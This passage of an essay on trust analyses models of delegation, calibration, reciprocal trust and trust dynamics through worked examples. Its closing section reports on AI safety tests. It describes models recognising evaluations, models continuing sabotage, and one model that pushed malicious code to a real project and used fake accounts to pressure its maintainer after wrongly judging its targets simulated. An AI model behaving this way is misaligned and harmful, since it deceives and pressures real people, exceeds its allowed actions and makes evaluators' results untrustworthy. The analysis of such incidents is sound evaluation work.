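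These results create a difficulty for the trust formula, because a safeguard that improves the circumstances may also lower B's willingness. Suppose A rates circumstances at 0.8, ability at 0.9 and willingness at 0.9, for a trust of about 0.65. A then adds monitoring, which raises circumstances to 0.95, and expects trust to reach 0.77. If the monitoring annoys B and lowers willingness to 0.7, the correct value is about 0.60, which is lower than before the monitoring was added.

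### Is the decision rule circular?

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that A can justify delegating to B by predicting beforehand that delegating will make B trustworthy. They are replying to the objection that the rule seems circular, since A delegates because B will be trustworthy, and B will be trustworthy only because A delegates.

The reply works for a simple request. "If A asks this friend, the children have a 75 percent chance of getting home" can be true even if A never asks, and A can have evidence for it, such as how the friend responded to earlier requests. Similarly, people water a plant because they predict that watering will make it grow, and nobody considers this circular reasoning.

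It is less complete when B responds to how confident A is, because A's estimate is then one of the causes of the thing A is estimating. Imagine a trustor in the Needy game whose partner can tell exactly how confident the trustor is. On the fitted curve, a trustor who is 50 percent confident faces a 61 percent chance that the partner will honor the trust. If the trustor learns this and becomes 61 percent confident, the chance rises to 70 percent. Confidence catches up with the partner's behavior only at about 85 percent. (The real trustors were nowhere near this. Their average stated confidence in the Needy game was 32 percent, while 52 percent of their partners honored the trust.)

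So A needs an estimate that will still be correct after B reacts to it, not just one made before the act. The curve for the Needy game has exactly one such estimate, so A can reason to a definite answer without assuming it at the start. A curve of a different shape could have two.

### Trust in return

One person's trust in another can also change how much the other trusts them. Suppose the friend who collects A's children goes on vacation and leaves A the keys to the house. Falcone and Castelfranchi give several reasons why A might now trust the friend more. The friend depends on A, and so would be foolish to treat A badly. Handing over the keys also shows a good opinion of A and suggests a lack of malice, since people who plan to cheat tend to be wary of others. Falcone and Miceli likewise treat trust as a special sign that the person who shows it is trustworthy.

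All of these are reasons to believe the friend is willing, but the friend drives no better than before. If A's three beliefs were each 0.9 and the keys raised the belief in the friend's willingness to 0.95, A's trust in the friend as a driver would go from 0.73 to 0.77. The sign is also easy to fake when little is at risk, and a swindler may well start by trusting the victim with something small.

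Distrust spreads in the same way. If the friend counts the spoons before leaving, A may doubt the character of someone who suspects a neighbor of stealing, and may also have less to lose by letting the friend down. But Falcone and Castelfranchi also allow for the opposite effects. B may trust a parent less for handing over the children without asking whether the car has seat belts, because that seems careless, and may see a parent who asks awkward questions about the car as someone to rely on.

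Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish this reciprocal trust from trust that is merely mutual. Suppose two passengers are waiting at a bus stop where someone has to raise a hand to stop the bus. Each sees the other and leaves it to them, so the bus drives past. Their trust was mutual because each relied on the other. It wasn't reciprocal, because neither knew that the other was relying on them, so this couldn't have been their reason for relying on the other.

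If either passenger had known that the other was relying on them, the bus would probably have stopped, because that passenger would have had reason to expect no help and to raise a hand. So when two people rely on each other for the same action, discovering the other's trust should lower one's own. In the case of the keys, discovering the friend's trust can raise A's, because the friend is relying on A for something different, looking after a house, and that gives A no reason to think the friend will stop collecting the children.

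## How much to rely on someone when trust keeps moving

A has to decide whether to send B to the school this afternoon, even though A's opinion of B changes with every outcome and B may change in response to that opinion. In 2000, Castelfranchi and Falcone addressed the simpler part of this problem by asking how a trustor can trust too much or too little.

### Too much trust and too little

A can be over-confident by overrating B and so missing the real risk. A can also judge B correctly but accept too much risk, like a parent who sends B to collect the children knowing that B turns up only half the time. Either way, A may give the task to someone who can't do it, check too little, and notice the failure late, when it is harder to repair. A may also leave too much to B's judgment. Telling a friend to "collect the children and do whatever seems best" is sensible only if the friend has good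 judgment.

Too much diffidence also causes problems. A passes over good helpers, waits for more proof than the task requires, and spends time on checks that get in B's way. A may also give such detailed instructions that B can't use local knowledge. For example, a friend told to wait at the front gate will stay there even if the teacher sends the children out at the back.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also count it as excessive caution when A keeps checking on B after learning enough to delegate. Suppose A spends a morning telephoning four more of B's references. This looks like excessive trust because A ends up with a high opinion of B, but that opinion is well founded, and A's mistake was spending the morning on unnecessary calls.

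Falcone and Castelfranchi offer two rules for finding the right amount of trust when one person, A, is deciding whether to rely on another, B. A should stop gathering evidence about B when the next piece seems to be worth less to the decision than the time and other resources needed to get it. A should delegate to B when the risk A accepts if B fails is smaller than the benefit A expects if B succeeds. The full version of the second rule also compares B with the other people A could ask and the other things A could do.

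To illustrate the rules with invented numbers, suppose A gains £20 if B collects the children, loses £30 if B fails, and trusts B at 0.729. The expected benefit is 0.729 × £20 = £14.58 and the expected loss is 0.271 × £30 = £8.13, so A should delegate. (Read this way, the second rule is Coleman's inequality again.) Further evidence could be worth at most £8.13 for this one afternoon, because even perfect foresight would only save A from the failures. If calling the references takes an hour that A values at £10, A should not call them.

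An hour of checking may be worth spending if it helps A for a whole school year but not if it helps for only one afternoon, so A has to decide how many afternoons to count. A more serious problem is that both rules use A's own estimate, so under the first rule the trustor who most needs to check sees the least reason to. Suppose A has wrongly come to trust B at 0.99. Perfect foresight now seems to be worth only 30p, so A stops checking. If B's real chance is 0.5, A loses an average of £5 every afternoon.

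### Should trust simply match trustworthiness?

Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness*, propose a simpler standard for teams of people and artificial agents. They define $x$'s trust in $y$ as $x$'s belief, $B_x$, about $y$'s trustworthiness, $TW_y$. Trust is appropriate when the belief is correct:

$$B_x(TW_y(x)) = TW_y(x)$$

The parentheses include $x$ because $y$ may be more trustworthy toward some people than toward others. Centeio Jorge and colleagues use a model from organizational research in which trustworthiness consists of ability, benevolence and integrity. A driver's ability is the same whoever is in the car, but the driver may care more about one passenger than another.

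Their example is a car that normally gives its driver instructions to follow but takes over when it detects danger. To decide when to take over, the car has to estimate whether the driver will follow an instruction. That depends partly on whether the driver trusts the car, so the car needs a belief about the driver's belief about the car. Falcone and Castelfranchi's trustor needs a similar belief about B to foresee how B will react to being trusted.

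The equation identifies parents who overrate or underrate B. It does not identify the parent who correctly puts B's chances at 50 percent and sends B anyway, or the one who spends a morning on references, because both have accurate beliefs. Centeio Jorge and colleagues leave risk and utility to later work, so they might well accept this. Their formulas for over-trust and under-trust also don't match the definition. The formulas compare the car's opinion of itself with its opinion of the driver, so a car that rated itself above its driver would count as trusting the driver too much, however little it trusted the driver.

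Calibrated reliance therefore takes an accurate estimate and also a decision that suits the stakes.

### Two estimates that both come true

When trust is self-fulfilling, more than one estimate of someone's reliability can be accurate. Suppose, in an example not taken from these papers, that B succeeds 90 percent of the time when A visibly trusts B, but 40 percent of the time when A shows doubt by telephoning twice and sending another parent to watch the gate. If A expects 90 percent and shows that confidence, the estimate is right. It is also right if A expects 40 percent and shows that doubt. A could keep records for a year in either case without finding a mistake. Both estimates satisfy the equation above, so A can't use accuracy to choose between them.

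A can get out of part of this puzzle by holding both figures at once. "90 percent if I show trust, 40 percent if I show doubt" is a single accurate belief, and what remains is a choice between ways of treating B. The stakes can settle that choice. With a gain of £20 from success, the average results are:

| What A does | If failure costs £30 | If failure costs £200 |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on B and shows trust | +£15 | −£2 |
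| Relies on B and shows doubt | −£10 | −£112 |
| Doesn't rely on B | £0 | £0 |

A should show trust in B when failure would cost £30, but make other arrangements when it would cost £200, even though trust in B would have been accurate and would have improved B's performance.

But a doubtful A has only ever seen B succeed 40 percent of the time. A has no evidence that B would do better with more trust, and plenty of people would not. A can find out with a low-stakes trial, such as visibly trusting B to deliver five parcels. The chance that B delivers at least four is about 92 percent if B responds to trust, but about 9 percent if B succeeds 40 percent of the time however A behaves. Losing a parcel or two matters little compared with information that could be worth £15 an afternoon. A still has to judge, though, whether whatever made B reliable with parcels will also get B to the school gate.

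If B gains something from doing the task well, A has more reason to expect B to succeed 90 percent of the time. A's doubt can also harm B. An employee who works under visible suspicion and succeeds 40 percent of the time may lose the job, and the employer's records will seem to justify the dismissal even though the suspicion caused many of the failures. That seems a good reason to try trust first when the sums are close, though a weaker one when B lacks skill.

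### When distrust cuts off the evidence

A trustor with a threshold of 0.7 would not rely on B at 40 percent, and so would get no results to learn from. Klein and Marx (2016), in *The Dynamics of Trust*, simulated a society in which everyone has this problem.

Their 1,500 agents move around a grid of 51 by 51 squares. In each round, agents pair off with neighbors, and one member of each pair decides whether to trust the other. They deal with each other as strangers and have no reputations. A fixed share of them, between 30 and 60 percent, always abuse trust, and the rest always honor it. Every agent has a trust score from 0 to 10, which represents how likely it thinks a stranger is to honor trust, and it trusts only if the score is at least 5. After trusting someone, it updates the score:

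$$\text{new score} = (1-\beta)\times \text{old score} + \beta \times E$$

$E$ is 10 if the other agent honored the trust and 0 if it did not. The weight $\beta$ is between 0.03 and 0.10. An agent also updates when it is the trustee, on the assumption that a stranger willing to trust has probably had good experiences with people. In that case, $E$ is 10 if the other agent trusts it and 0 if the other agent refuses.

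Suppose $\beta$ is 0.10 and an agent with a score of 5.2 trusts a cheat. Its score falls to 4.68, so it stops trusting and can no longer discover that most strangers are honest. It can recover only if someone trusts it, which would bring the score back to 5.21. In a neighborhood where nobody trusts anybody, the score drops to 4.21, then 3.79, and on toward 0. When Klein and Marx switched off learning from being trusted, no run ended in trust.

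Across 30,720 runs, almost every society ended with either universal trust or universal distrust. The average score at the start had a very large effect on which it was:

| Average starting score | Runs that ended in trust |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 6 | 93% |
| 7 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 99.9% |

The actual number of cheats mattered much less, as doubling their share from 30 to 60 percent lowered the share of trusting runs from 58 to 42 percent. Klein and Marx (2018), in *Generalized Trust in the Mirror*, found the same imbalance in 46,080 further runs and explained why distrust is more stable. Trusting agents learn both from trusting and from being trusted, while distrusting agents learn only from being trusted, so they get half as much information. In a distrusting group all of that information is negative, whereas agents in a trusting group still meet an occasional cheat and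 never become completely certain.

Too much trust can also last, for a different reason. If everyone trusts but 60 percent are cheats, an agent's $E$ averages 4 when it trusts and is always 10 when others trust it. The two roles are equally common, so scores settle around 7, well above the threshold, although most strangers would cheat. Agents keep getting evidence about cheats, but the trust they receive from others outweighs it.

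The agents' honesty never changes, so in both states a false belief persists without becoming true. In the 90 and 40 percent example, by contrast, the belief makes itself true.

The simulation reduces trust to one number, a simplification that Falcone and Castelfranchi reject and that Klein and Marx acknowledge as an idealization. An agent with separate beliefs might refuse to lend strangers money but still let them carry a bag, and so keep gathering evidence about them. Klein and Marx also tried a version in which agents remembered and preferred partners who had recently proved honest twice, but this made no significant difference to how often trust emerged.

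The percentages depend on this model, but the trap can arise for any trustor who learns mainly by relying on people and stops relying on them below a threshold. Falcone and Castelfranchi's trustor can fit that description. The remedy is to count what A learns from relying on B as part of the benefit. With £20 to gain and £30 to lose, A breaks even at a trust of 0.60. At 0.58, A expects to lose £1 by sending B. Under the second rule from 2000, applied to one afternoon, A would not send B, even though £1 is a low price for finding out whether B is better than A thinks.

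### Trust taken from others

A can also learn about B by asking someone who has already relied on B. In their 2001 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that a recommendation should count only as far as A trusts the recommender as a judge of that task. A has good reason to listen when A's doctor recommends a nurse, but much less when the same doctor, just as honest, recommends a stockbroker.

Suppose half of all nurses and half of all stockbrokers are good, and the doctor judges nine out of ten nurses correctly but only five out of ten stockbrokers. The doctor's recommendation then raises the chance that the nurse is good from 50 to 90 percent but leaves the chance for the stockbroker at 50. Centeio Jorge and colleagues point out that trustworthiness can depend on who is trusting, so A should also ask whether the nurse will treat A as well as the nurse treats the doctor.

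People often copy others' trust without asking for a recommendation. A newcomer to the school sees five families sending their children home with B and decides to do the same. Falcone and Castelfranchi warn that imitation misleads when the apparent sources are not independent. If B starts with an even chance of being reliable and each family judged B separately with 70 percent accuracy, their agreement makes B about 99 percent likely to be reliable. If one family judged and the other four copied it, the probability is only 70 percent. The newcomer sees the same five families in both cases. Joining them makes B look safer to the next newcomer without adding any evidence.

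Klein and Marx's agents constantly make the mistake of taking a stranger's trust as a sign of good experiences, when the stranger may be trusting only because others have. A parent at the school gate can do better by asking each family what it has seen B do, because families that only copied others' trust will have little to report. Refusals need the same check, because if one parent turns B down over a misunderstanding and the others follow, B gets no chance to prove them wrong.

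### AI agents that know they are being tested

Falcone and Castelfranchi's argument about causes extends to safety tests of current AI models, though their trust papers do not discuss them. If a model behaves well in a test, the cause may be the model or the test, since a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. On their view, the tester should find out which it was before trusting the model more. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models continue sabotage that is already under way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did, but AISI advises caution about these results, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations. One remedy is to make the test harder to recognize, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using scenarios that models could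 not reliably distinguish from real use.

A bad test result is harder to excuse. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators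 to count such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model seems to think that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could do the same at work. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated. Only an improvement from training would give users a reason to rely on the newer models more when no one is testing them.
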